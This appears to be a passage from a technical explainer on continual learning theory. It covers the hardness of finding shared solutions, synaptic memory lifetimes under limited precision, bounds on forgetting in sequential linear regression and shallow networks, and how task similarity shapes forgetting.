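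Convex sets can be tractable even without flat sides. Suppose a task's solutions are the settings whose loss is below some threshold, and the loss is convex, as it is in logistic regression. A convex loss never falls below any of its tangents. If the learner tries a setting whose loss is too high, the tangent there gives a linear inequality that every solution satisfies and the failed setting violates. For example, half the squared error on task A at (3, 0) is 2, and it rises at a rate of 2 as w₁ increases. Every perfect solution must therefore have 2 + 2(w₁ − 3) ≤ 0, or w₁ ≤ 2, which rules out (3, 0).

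The ellipsoid method can combine such inequalities to approximate a shared solution to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, if the learner knows a limit on the size of the weights. But the learner must be able to compute the old tasks' losses and gradients at weights it has never visited. For logistic regression, this can mean keeping the old data. Checking for a shared solution is simpler still for methods that confine each weight to an interval, since they only need to compare the ends of the intervals.

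Without convexity, no algorithm can find a shared solution for every sequence of tasks in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if it remembers everything. This result concerns exact solutions on the hardest sequences, so it does not rule out approximate methods. Knoblauch and colleagues note that many NP-hard problems have fast approximation algorithms with guarantees, and that nobody had yet tried to derive one for continual learning.

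In the neuron example, a small tolerance can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the final task has 60 numbers and the learner may output up to 1% of the largest number instead of exactly 0. It can round every number to a multiple of one six-thousandth of the largest, which changes the total by at most 0.5% of the largest number, whichever signs it chooses. The rounded totals can take only about 720,000 values. The learner can add the numbers one at a time and record which totals are reachable. This takes about 43 million steps, compared with about 10¹⁸ combinations of signs.

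Other problems are hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to meet noticeably more than seven-eighths of the conditions in a 3-SAT problem, even when the problem has a solution. Random guessing already meets seven-eighths on average if each condition involves three different variables. A guarantee for an approximate continual learner would therefore have to rely on something specific about the model or the tasks.

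The difficulty of training also depends on the size of the model. The neuron is hard to train because it has barely enough weights for its tasks. A network with somewhat more hidden neurons than training examples can usually fit any consistent set of outputs by adjusting only its last layer, which only requires solving linear equations. Fitting the examples does not ensure good predictions on new inputs, but the worst cases for small networks are still a poor guide to the training of overparameterised ones.

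## How long can memories last in synapses of limited precision?

The limits so far assume that a learner can store each weight precisely and that the weight stays the same until the learner changes it. In a brain, the strength of a synapse (the connection between two nerve cells) acts as a weight, and its precision is low. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) cites an estimate that biological synapses have at most 26 distinguishable strengths, and some experiments suggest as few as two. In such synapses, each new memory overwrites part of the earlier ones. Theoretical neuroscientists have calculated how long a memory can survive this overwriting, and in the simplest case one formula covers both how strongly a network stores a memory and how fast it loses it.

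### Signal, noise and lifetime

Suppose a memory specifies a desired change for each of N synapses, either stronger (+1) or weaker (−1), in a random pattern. We can test for a trace of it later by multiplying each synapse's current strength by its desired change and adding up the products. If no trace is left, the positive and negative products cancel, apart from random fluctuation. The signal is the average amount by which the sum exceeds zero, and the noise is the standard deviation of the fluctuation. The memory lifetime is the number of later memories stored before the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1.

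The threshold of 1 is a convention. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005) point out in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* that any other fixed threshold gives the same dependence on N. The threshold is also lenient, because at a ratio of 1 an observer who could read every synapse perfectly would still misjudge whether an event was old or new about 31% of the time.

Models from the 1980s, such as John Hopfield's, let synapses grow without limit. Each memory adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the strength of each of N synapses, and nothing removes that contribution, so the signal stays at N. After t further memories the noise is √(Nt), so the signal-to-noise ratio is √(N/t). It reaches 1 when t = N, so a million synapses could hold a million memories. By then a typical strength is about 1,000 steps from zero. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) cite Fusi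 and Abbott's 2007 analysis of bounded synapses to say that limiting strengths to a range of about √N would preserve this capacity, but they consider even that range unrealistically large.

In *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, Amit and Fusi (1994) gave each synapse a fixed number of stable levels and found that capacity could be as low as the logarithm of the number of neurons. Such a network can still keep learning, because new memories gradually replace old ones. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) call this the palimpsest property in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*. A network with unlimited synaptic strengths lacks this property and loses old and new memories together when it has stored too much.

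### Plasticity against retention

The trade-off is easiest to derive for synapses with only two strengths, −1 and +1. Before a memory arrives, about half the synapses already have the strength needed to store it. Each of the others switches with probability q, so qN/2 synapses switch. Each switch adds 2 to the sum of products, which rises from 0 to qN. The noise is √N, the typical size of a sum of N independent values of ±1. The initial signal-to-noise ratio is therefore q√N.

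Each later memory gives a synapse another chance, with the same probability q, to take on a value unrelated to the first memory. The share of synapses that have escaped this after t memories is about e^(−qt), which gives

signal-to-noise ratio = q√N e^(−qt).

A larger q makes the memory stronger at first and also makes it fade faster. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the lifetime, ln(q√N)/q. With a million synapses:

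| Switching probability q | Initial ratio | Lifetime in memories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 230 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 368 |

The last row is the longest lifetime that these synapses allow. Calculus puts the maximum at q = e/√N, where the initial ratio is e, about 2.7, and the lifetime is √N/e. If S is the initial ratio, the whole trade-off is

lifetime = √N × ln(S)/S.

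The exponential assumes that opportunities for change reach each synapse at random moments, on average one per memory, so some synapses get none for a while. If every memory instead gave every synapse exactly one opportunity, q = 1 would erase each memory as soon as the next one came. The two versions agree closely for small q, so the difference matters only when q is large.

With q = 1, raising the number of synapses N from a million to a billion extends the lifetime only from 7 memories to about 10. Fusi and colleagues estimate very roughly that ordinary brain activity gives each synapse an opportunity to change every 5 seconds. At that rate, a memory stored in a million synapses would last about 30 seconds and one stored in a billion about a minute. Tuning q to N makes the lifetime grow as √N, but then the initial ratio stays at 2.7 regardless of N, which doesn't fit the experience that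 memories start vivid and then fade.

These lifetimes are short because every new memory may alter every synapse, and nothing protects the synapses that older memories depend on. The counting bound in bits does not explain them, since an ordinary computer memory of a million bits could keep a 20-bit fingerprint of each of 50,000 events by writing each fingerprint in a separate location.

Giving synapses more levels of strength helps a little. If strengthening and weakening are in balance, m levels extend the memory lifetime by a factor of about m², because a synapse moving randomly up and down takes about m² steps to cross the range. But Fusi and colleagues found that even small imbalances remove most of this gain, and for a fixed m the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of N. In *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity*, van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett (2012) calculated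 that storage improves by only about 18% if strong synapses resist further strengthening instead of stopping abruptly at a maximum.

Amit and Fusi found that a network can retain more memories with sparse coding, where each memory involves only a few active neurons and so disturbs few synapses. If the active fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/n in a network of n neurons, the number of memories can grow almost as n², though each memory then contains less information. Benna and Fusi doubt that the active fraction can keep shrinking in very large circuits.

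### Synapses with hidden states

A more promising remedy gives each synapse internal states that affect how easily its strength changes, but not the strength itself. In the cascade model of Fusi and colleagues, a synapse is either weak or strong and also sits at one of n levels. At the top level, it switches strength whenever storing a memory requires it. The probability of switching halves with each level down, apart from a small adjustment at the last. When a memory requires the strength the synapse already has, the synapse may move to a lower level and become harder to change. When it switches, it returns to the top level.

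At any moment some synapses are easy to change and others are hard to change, so the network records a new memory strongly in the easy ones and keeps part of it for a long time in the hard ones. The signal-to-noise ratio falls roughly as t^(−3/4) for a long period instead of exponentially. For a million synapses with 15 levels, a formula Fusi and colleagues fitted to their simulations gives an initial ratio of about 160 and a lifetime of about 860 memories. The best two-state synapse has an initial ratio of 2.7 and a lifetime of 368 memories.

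Their paper also gives a longer lifetime for a million synapses, about 14 hours. That estimate takes the lifetime to be N^(2/3) opportunities for change and leaves out the constants. With the constants of the fitted formula, the lifetime is 860 opportunities, or a little over an hour at 5 seconds each.

### A limit for every synapse with M states

The cascade is only one possible design, and a better one might exist. In *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) looked for limits that hold for all designs. Their model synapse has M internal states, each of which counts as weak or strong. One table gives the probabilities of moving between states when a memory requires strengthening the synapse, and another gives them when a memory requires weakening it. The tables can contain any probabilities.

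They prove that the initial ratio never exceeds √N, and that a synapse that reaches this limit behaves exactly like a two-state switch with q = 1. They also bound the area under the curve of the ratio over time, measured in memories, by √N(M − 1). The proof shows that small adjustments to any synapse's tables can improve it until its states form a simple chain, with each memory moving it at most one step up or down. The area is largest when a synapse that reaches either end of the chain rarely leaves it. Such synapses forget slowly but record new memories weakly, because few of them are near the point where weak turns into strong at any time.

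Combining the two limits gives a ceiling on the ratio at each age t:

- up to t = M − 1, the ceiling is √N e^(−t/(M−1));
- after that, it is √N(M − 1)/(et).

The second expression falls to 1 at

longest possible lifetime = √N(M − 1)/e.

With M = 2 and a million synapses, the limit is 368, the same as the best lifetime in the table. Ten states raise it to about 3,300 memories and 100 states to about 36,400. The 15-level cascade has 30 states, since each level has a weak and a strong version, so its limit is about 10,700, more than ten times the lifetime it achieves.

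The bound also implies that the cascade's memory lifetime cannot keep growing as N^(2/3) indefinitely, because the number of levels the cascade needs grows only as the logarithm of N. A separate calculation by Fusi and colleagues gives growth as √N, the rate given for the model in later work.

One step in the argument for the ceiling is less secure than the rest. The curve of any such synapse is a sum of exponentials, and the two limits together give the ceiling if every term is positive. But a synapse that shows a change only after a delay also has negative terms. Two large terms of opposite sign and nearly equal time constants can satisfy both limits and still exceed the late part of the ceiling by almost 50%. A real synapse may not be able to do this. When Lahiri and Ganguli ran numerical searches over synapses with 12 states, the best they found stayed below the ceiling. The gap was clear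 at early ages, where they suspect a further constraint applies. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) also notes that a single synapse need not follow the whole ceiling, because each point on it comes from optimizing for one age.

### Getting close to one memory per synapse

The factor M − 1 suggests using synapses with several internal variables, because their number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Benna and Fusi use such synapses to bring the memory lifetime close to N. They first ask how slowly a memory can fade without the synaptic strengths growing too large. If a memory's contribution to a synapse shrinks with age as r(t), the variance of the strength is the sum of r(t)² over all past memories. For r = 1/√t, this is the sum of 1/t, which grows only logarithmically with the number of memories. With any slower power-law decay, the variance grows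 much faster.

They then build a synapse that fades at this rate, which they explain with a row of connected beakers. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and storing a memory adds or removes liquid there. The change spreads slowly along the row, and liquid also flows back, so the later beakers keep pulling the first towards the level left by older memories. If each beaker is twice the size of the previous one and each connecting tube half as wide, the first level returns to normal as 1/√t for a time that grows exponentially with the number of beakers, so only a few are needed.

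Leaving aside details of the construction, a million synapses with this decay have an initial ratio of about 270 and a lifetime of about 72,000 memories:

| Synapse | Initial ratio | Lifetime in memories |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, longest lifetime | 2.7 | 368 |
| Cascade with 15 levels | about 160 | about 860 |
| Connected beakers, idealized | about 270 | about 72,000 |
| Unlimited strength | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

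The result still holds when the variables are stored with limited precision. In simulations with 12 variables, each had 35 possible values, and performance hardly changed when the slower variables had progressively fewer, down to two for the slowest. This matters for biology because it is much easier to hold one of two values for years than one of 35.

The synapse still has to store about 51 bits (ten variables with 35 values each), compared with 1 bit for a two-state switch. If Lahiri and Ganguli's bound applied, matching the lifetime of unlimited synapses would take at least 2,719 states, or about 12 bits, but their proof covers synapses with two visible strengths, and the first beaker has many. The design tolerates large errors in the sizes of beakers and tubes, but its performance drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. In *Efficient online learning with low-precision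 synaptic variables*, the same researchers propose similar constructions for neuron-imitating chips, whose coarse weights limit how much they can learn while running.

### When memories are not random

All these results assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse. A real neuron receives signals only through its own synapses, so the calculated lifetimes are upper limits. Benna and Fusi checked two small circuits and found that the number of memories grew with N as predicted, provided N counts only synapses that change independently. In a fully connected network of 1,000 neurons, N is then 1,000 rather than one million, because different neurons receive nearly the same inputs.

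The other main assumption is that memories are random and unrelated, so each new one only interferes with the old ones. Benna and Fusi defend this by arguing that a brain may first remove whatever resembles existing knowledge and store only the rest. The assumption is much less suitable for a learner whose tasks have a lot in common.

The two-state model can be extended to memories that resemble each other. If each later memory has a 50.5% chance of requiring the same change at a given synapse as the tracked memory, the average product settles at 0.01 instead of 0. With a million independent synapses, the signal-to-noise ratio levels off at 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the trace never disappears. This permanent trace reflects only what the memories have in common, so an observer could use it to recognise the type of event but not to tell whether a particular event had occurred.

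Structure therefore relaxes the limit for knowledge that memories share, but not for the details that distinguish them. Hidden states remain useful for realistic inputs. Ji-An, Stefanini and colleagues (2022), in *Face familiarity detection with complex synapses*, found that this added synaptic complexity also helped in recognising familiar faces, which are far from random patterns.

### Different synapses, same function

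A network may keep performing a task after its original pattern of synaptic strengths is gone. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyzes linear networks with two layers of weights in order to compare the internal activity of different networks, but its analysis also suggests an objection to applying the limits above to whole networks. It describes the full set of weights that solve a task. This set is very large because one can apply any invertible transformation to the first layer and undo it in the second without changing the output. The weights can therefore change a lot without any forgetting.

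The simplest case has two synapses in a row, so that the output is w₁w₂x. The output is x whether both strengths are 1 or both are −1. A network that always flipped the two together would preserve its function permanently, although neither synapse kept any record of its original strength. But if new memories overwrite the two synapses at random and independently, the trace of each one fades as e^(−qt), and the trace of their product fades as e^(−2qt), twice as fast. Equivalent settings help only if something, such as replay of old examples, steers the changes towards them.

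Unreliable synapses, which put memories most at risk, also reduce the number of equivalent settings a network can safely use. Braun and colleagues prove that requiring robustness to noise in the inputs barely constrains internal activity, but requiring robustness to noise in the weights does constrain it. For example, the weight pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) both multiply their input by 6. If each weight varies randomly by a small amount, the variance of the output is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second.

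Synapse settings that compute the same function don't add to a network's memory capacity. For example, two synapses in series, each with strength ±1, have four possible settings but can compute only two functions, x and −x. They therefore take two bits to store but can hold only one bit of memory.

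## How much does ordinary gradient training forget?

Even with precise weights and compatible tasks, a learner can forget because of the path its training takes. The simplest continual learner trains on each task in turn and keeps only its weights from one task to the next. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out how much an overparameterised linear model trained this way can forget in the worst case. They assume that the tasks share a solution and that the learner trains on each task until its error on that task is zero.

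### Learning as a chain of projections

Gradient training on a linear task changes the weights only in directions that are combinations of the task's inputs. These directions are perpendicular to the task's solution set, so training moves the weights to the point in the set nearest to where they started, which is called a projection. This is why training on task B took the two-weight model from (1, 0) to (2, 1), the nearest point on task B's line.

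If the learner keeps alternating between the two tasks, it gradually approaches the shared solution (1, 2):

| Step | Task | Weights | Output on A (should be 1) | Squared distance from (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | A | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | B | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | (1½, 1½) | 1½ | ½ |
| 5 | A | (1, 1½) | 1 | ¼ |
| 6 | B | (1¼, 1¾) | 1¼ | ⅛ |

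Each round of training halves the error that learning B causes on A. The distance from the shared solution never increases, even at steps where the learner forgets. The shared solution lies in each task's solution set, and training on a task moves the weights at right angles to that set. By Pythagoras' theorem, each move therefore reduces the squared distance to the shared solution by the square of the move's length.

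The squared moves can therefore never add up to more than the starting value, which is 5 here. In a long sequence most moves must be small, and a small move means the model was already nearly right about the new task before training on it. So the learner gets better at upcoming tasks on average, whatever order they come in, but not necessarily at old ones.

When each task has one example, this procedure is the method that Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving a system of linear equations by satisfying one equation at a time. It converges only if the tasks share a solution. For example, a learner that alternates between the conflicting tasks A and C switches its output between 1 and 3 forever.

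### Near-total forgetting in a single pass

Evron and colleagues scale the problem so that forgetting, measured as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, can be at most 1. They prove that if the learner sees each task once, some sequences of k tasks bring forgetting to within about 1/√k of that maximum, even though one solution fits all the tasks. In their construction, each task is similar to the one before, so training barely moves the learner closer to that solution. Most of the tasks are also close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last.

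The same construction works with only two weights. Suppose the first 910 tasks all require the output 0 for the input (0, 1). In each of the next 90 tasks, the input is one degree closer to (1, 0), which it reaches in the last one, task A. Every required output is the one that the weights (1, 0) give, so those weights solve all 1,000 tasks.

The model starts at (0, 0), which already solves the first 910 tasks. Each later task moves the weights by less than 0.018, and together these moves take them around a quarter of a circle centred on the shared solution, to about (1, 0.99). The model now outputs 0.99 instead of 0 on the first 910 tasks. Its average squared error over all 1,000 tasks is 0.93, compared with 0.046 for a model that never trained. Yet its error on each task was at most 0.018 just before it learned that task.

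### Returning to the same tasks

Forgetting can't stay this high if the learner keeps returning to the same tasks. Suppose it goes through T tasks in a fixed cycle, for k steps in total, where each step means training on one task to convergence. For three or more tasks and more than T rounds, Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting is at most about

T² × the smaller of 1/√k and d/k,

where d is the number of weights. They also show that some collections of tasks reach at least T²/(65k). If each step instead draws one of the tasks at random, the expected forgetting is at most 9d/k, however many tasks there are. (In both bounds, d can be reduced by the number of independent examples in a task, using the largest task for the cycle and the average for random order.)

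A variant of the turning tasks shows where a factor of T² can come from. Suppose each of 100 tasks turns the input by 1.8°, so that a full round makes half a turn. One round reduces the distance from the shared solution by about 5%, so the learner needs about 20 rounds, or 2,000 steps, to make substantial progress. With twice as many tasks, each round is twice as long and reduces the distance by about half as much, so the learner needs about four times as many steps. If the tasks come in random order instead, consecutive tasks usually differ by a large angle, and each step halves the squared distance on average.

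These are worst-case guarantees, and some are very weak. For ten tasks in a cycle, the T²/√k bound falls below 1 only after 10,000 steps, or 1,000 rounds. A later bound by Kong and others, about T³/k, is roughly 0.1 at 10,000 steps, ignoring constants.

Forgetting can become negligible long before the weights reach the joint solution. Suppose the solution lines of two tasks cross at an angle of 1°. Each step then reduces the distance from the crossing point by 0.015%, so halving it takes about 4,500 steps, and smaller angles make this arbitrarily slow. But the weights always stay in the narrow gap between the two lines. Their error on either task is at most 1.7% of their distance from the crossing point, so the learner hardly forgets. Evron and colleagues show that forgetting after ten rounds is below 0.01 for any two tasks, although no such general bound exists for the distance. The remaining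 distance can still cause errors on other inputs, and nearly all of it would appear as error on an input that points along the gap.

A learner can also do better by returning the average of its weights over all steps instead of the final weights. The bounds then fall to about T²/k for cycles and 1/k for random order, and do not depend on d. The learner state must then hold a second set of weights.

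### Better guarantees for random order

The bound of 9d/k isn't useful for a large model, since with a million weights it would take about nine million steps to become informative. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on d in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They show that fully learning a linear task is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method that updates the weights on one randomly drawn piece of data at a time. The loss for this step is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. A step of size 1 on that loss lands on the set, so results about SGD also apply to forgetting.

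Most existing SGD results did not apply because they covered smaller steps or averaged weights. Evron and colleagues proved new bounds, including one of about 1/k^(1/4) that holds for any number of weights. They also proved the first bounds for random order without repetition, which show that shuffling alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences.

For example, when the 1,000 tasks that caused near-total forgetting are shuffled, most of the 90 turned tasks come just before one of the 910 identical ones, and each such pair moves the weights towards (1, 0). A pair whose first task is turned by 60° cuts the weights' distance from that point to a quarter. By the end of one pass, forgetting is practically zero.

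Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) have since improved the general bound to 1/√k in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) changed the training in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, adding a penalty on the squared distance from the previous weights. A penalty of well-chosen fixed strength gives a bound of about (log k)/k, and one that grows stronger along the sequence gives 1/k.

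After k random draws, even a learner with unlimited memory cannot guarantee an average loss below about 1/k over all the tasks, because it may not have seen some of them. If one unusual task makes up a fraction 1/k of the collection, the learner has about a 37% chance of never seeing it in k steps, and failing on it can raise the average loss by as much as about 1/k.

These papers include explicit constants, so we can compare their guarantees for a model with a million weights, trained on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 independent examples each. Training takes 10,000 steps in random order, and the problem is scaled so that an untrained model's average loss is at most ½.

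| Source | Training | Bound shrinks as | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | plain | d/k | no useful guarantee |
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | plain | √d/k | 0.018 |
| Attia and colleagues | plain | 1/√k | 0.03 |
| Levinstein and colleagues | fixed penalty | (log k)/k | 0.005 |
| Levinstein and colleagues | growing penalty | 1/k | 0.002 |

The 0.018 depends on the size of the problem. With 100 times as many weights and tasks, it would be 0.18, but the bounds below it in the table would not change.

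The growing penalty reduces plasticity. For a sequence of 100 steps, its strength rises about fifty-fold, from 4.3 to 219 times the squared scale of the data. The learner closes at most 19% of the gap to the current task's solution set at the first step, and less than 0.5% at the last. It hardly learns from the final task, but still does well on average because the tasks share a solution and come in random order, so it has already learned most of what the last task requires from earlier ones. The learner must also know the length of the sequence in advance. Taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task works equally well.

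Levinstein and colleagues left open whether plain training could match this rate without a penalty. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026), a preprint from October, gives a proof that it can, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper's bound covers every constant step size up to twice the one that solves a task exactly, and the paper applies it to forgetting. If the proof holds, the penalty is not essential for linear models trained on tasks in random order.

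A learner that can choose the order of its tasks might try to beat random order by always picking the task most unlike the last one. In experiments by Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, this reduced the average loss faster than random order did. But they also prove that it can fail catastrophically if the learner sees each task only once. If tasks may repeat, the loss is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as 1/k^(1/3), a slower rate than those known for random order.

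### A network with a hidden layer

Linear models can't learn new features, which is much of what neural networks do. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, analyze a network with one hidden layer on tasks that are versions of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Each task has two perpendicular directions. Inputs near either end of the first have the label 1, and inputs near either end of the second have the label −1. No linear classifier can solve these tasks, because opposite inputs have the same label.

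The network has m hidden neurons. Each squares a weighted sum of the d inputs, and the output is the sum of these squares, each with a fixed sign. The learner trains on each task by plain gradient descent, with no stored data and no penalty.

If the network is wide enough, its individual weights barely move, and training on a task changes the output for an input x by approximately

τ × xᵀAx,

where τ is the training time (the step size times the number of steps) and A is the average of y·xxᵀ over the task's examples, with y as the label. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the clusters with labels 1 and −1, a very large sample gives A = ½(μ₊μ₊ᵀ − μ₋μ₋ᵀ). The random noise in the inputs adds the same amount for both labels, so it cancels.

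This formula describes both learning and forgetting in the network. Taheri and colleagues set the length of each centre at about 1/√d, so training changes the output at the task's own centres by about τ/(2d²). The training time needed to reach a given output therefore grows as d². With 100 inputs, reaching an output of 1 requires a training time of about 20,000. At the centres of an earlier task whose directions are perpendicular to μ₊ and μ₋, xᵀAx is zero, so the learner forgets nothing.

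Three imperfections make forgetting possible, and each corresponds to one term in their bound:

- With a limited number of examples n, A contains sampling errors that overlap with earlier tasks. This term shrinks as 1/√n.
- Real inputs lie a little way from their centres, so they overlap slightly with the directions of later tasks.
- In a network of limited width, the weights move far enough for the approximation to fail. This term shrinks as 1/√m but grows with the square of the training time.

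The n in the first term is the sample size of the later tasks, so more data for a new task helps the network retain earlier ones. In the researchers' experiments with handwritten digits, a network learned to tell zeros from ones using 50 examples, then twos from threes. It generally forgot less of the first task when the second had more examples.

Training longer on each task increased forgetting in a run of six XOR tasks. Doubling the number of steps per task lowered the loss on the first task immediately after learning it, but raised that loss by the end of the sequence. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 neurons helped, but going on to 10,000 made almost no difference.

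The theorem guarantees that forgetting approaches zero as the number of inputs d grows, if the number of examples n is about d²T and the number of hidden neurons m is at least about d⁸T⁴, where T is the number of tasks and logarithms are ignored. For 10 inputs and two tasks, this means 200 examples but 1.6 billion hidden neurons, far more than the experiments needed. The bound on forgetting also shrinks slowly, as a power of 1/log d, and the theorem allows the number of tasks to grow no faster than a power of log d.

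The theorem also requires all the directions of all the tasks to be exactly perpendicular. Suppose a later task's μ₊ makes an angle of 60° with an earlier task's μ₋ and there is no other overlap. By the formula for xᵀAx, learning the later task cancels a quarter of what the network had learned at that centre, since cos² 60° = ¼, and four such tasks would cancel all of it. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but real tasks often depend on the same features. Taheri and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to overlapping tasks, though with much more complicated bounds.

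They also find that a penalty on moving away from the previous weights doesn't fundamentally improve these results. At infinite width, it is equivalent to training with a smaller step size. This is compatible with the penalty's benefit in linear regression, where it also works by making the learner move less.

### How far this applies to deep networks

The linear results apply directly when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer with squared error, provided the tasks share a solution in that layer. They also describe extremely wide networks whose features barely change during training, which is called the neural tangent kernel or lazy regime. Taheri and colleagues also work in this regime and leave networks whose features change to future work.

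Ordinary networks may not meet the conditions of the linear theorems. The theorems assume that the learner trains on each task to convergence, but in a network of realistic width, training that long moves the weights far enough to change the features. Taheri and colleagues describe a related dispute about whether width reduces forgetting. Mirzadeh and others found that wider networks always forget less, whereas Wenger and others found that the benefit disappears when training continues to convergence. Graldi and others later concluded that width helps only in the lazy regime, where training stops early. In Störk's experiments, a formula for fixed features predicted forgetting poorly in deeper networks, which also suggests that changes in the features matter.

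*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends some of this geometry to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. It shows that if the tasks share a solution and training uses a vanishingly weak regularisation penalty, learning the tasks one after another again amounts to projecting the weights onto each task's solution set.

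But the solution sets of deep networks can be curved or in separate pieces, and then a projection can move the weights away from the shared solutions. The neuron that outputs the absolute value of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is again an example. The first task requires the output 1 for the input (1, 0), the second requires 1 for (0, 1), and the third requires 2 for (1, 1). Only the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) solve all three. If the weights are at (1, −0.1) after the first task, training on the second takes them to the nearest point that solves it, (1, −1). Their distance from the nearest shared solution grows from 1.1 to 2, which cannot happen in a linear model.

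## Do similar tasks cause more forgetting or less?

Bounds on gradient training cover the worst possible set of tasks, but most real tasks resemble one another to some degree. Some studies have found that a learner forgets least when the new task is similar to the old one, some that it forgets most, and others that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "similar".

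### The angle between two tasks

Suppose that each task has one example, that the two inputs are arrows of length 1 that meet at an angle θ, and that the tasks share a solution. After the first task, the weights lie at some distance D from the shared solution, in a direction perpendicular to the first input. Training on the second task moves the weights along the second input until the error is zero, which takes a move of length D sin θ. That move changes the output on the first task by its length times cos θ. The first task had no error before, so its squared error is now

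D² sin²θ cos²θ.

The inputs of tasks A and B meet at 45°. After task A, the two-weight model is at (1, 0), a distance of 2 from the shared solution (1, 2). The formula gives 4 × ½ × ½ = 1, which is right, since the model then outputs 2 on task A instead of 1. (Task B's input is longer than 1, but only its direction affects the move.)

For a fixed D, forgetting is greatest at 45°, where sin²θ cos²θ is 0.25. At 10° or 80° it is only about 0.03. At 10° the model has already learned nearly everything the second task requires from the first, so the weights barely move. At 80° they may move a long way, but in a direction that hardly affects the first task's output. At 45° the weights move fairly far, and a large part of that movement affects the first task's output.

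If the learner keeps alternating between the tasks, each step is a projection that multiplies the distance from the shared solution by cos θ. After n rounds, the squared error on the first task is

D² sin²θ (cos²θ)^(2n−1).

With D = 1, this gives:

| Angle | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |
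| 80° | 0.029 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting after n rounds satisfies sin²θ = 1/(2n). It falls from 45° after one round to about 24° after three and 13° after ten. Forgetting fades quickly when the angle is large. Nearly parallel tasks cause little forgetting at first, but it takes many rounds to fade.

Evron and colleagues derived this formula in their 2022 paper, with an extra factor of ½ because they average over both tasks. They used it to respond to Doan and others, who had concluded that forgetting gets worse as tasks become more alike. Evron and colleagues traced that conclusion to a loose upper bound and found, by exact calculation, that it holds only after the learner has repeated the tasks several times.

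Tasks with several examples have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any combination of the first task's inputs and any combination of the second's. The next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. Evron and colleagues prove that learning the second task causes no forgetting of the first, for every set of required outputs that the tasks can jointly satisfy, if and only if each principal angle is 0° or 90°. A new task can therefore reuse some of the old task's input directions and add many new ones without causing forgetting, as long as the new directions are perpendicular to all of the old task's.

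### Similar inputs with different answers

The distance D depends on the answers that the tasks require, which the angle alone does not reveal. Suppose the model starts with all its weights at zero and the first task requires the output 1. The model's output on the second input is then cos θ. If the second task also requires 1, the output must rise by 1 − cos θ, and the first task's output changes by cos θ times that amount. If the second task requires −1, the output must fall by 1 + cos θ instead. The squared error on the first task is therefore

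- cos²θ (1 − cos θ)² if the answers are the same;
- cos²θ (1 + cos θ)² if the answers are opposite.

| Angle between inputs | Same answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0002 | 3.8 |
| 30° | 0.013 | 2.6 |
| 60° | 0.063 | 0.56 |
| 80° | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

When the tasks have the same answer, forgetting peaks with the inputs 60° apart and never exceeds 1/16. When they have opposite answers, forgetting is worst when the inputs are nearly identical and falls steadily as they separate. At 10°, the tasks with opposite answers still share a solution, but it is more than 11 units from the starting point. Evron and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the shared solution lies within 1 unit of the starting point.

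### The experiments that found a peak

In 2020, before most of this theory existed, Ramasesh and colleagues studied how task similarity affects forgetting, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained three kinds of image network, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, long enough to fit their training images. Each network learned five categories and then the other five. Accuracy on the first five fell from 87% to 48% for DenseNet, from 77% to 59% for ResNet and from 80% to 59% for VGG.

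Two further experiments seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network first learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, or two vehicles. It then learned another pair of categories. It forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In the other experiment, the network began with four categories, deer, dog, ship and truck, and then learned to tell cats from horses. This time the dissimilar categories did better, since ship and truck suffered less than deer and dog. (In VGG, truck was an exception and behaved like the animals.)

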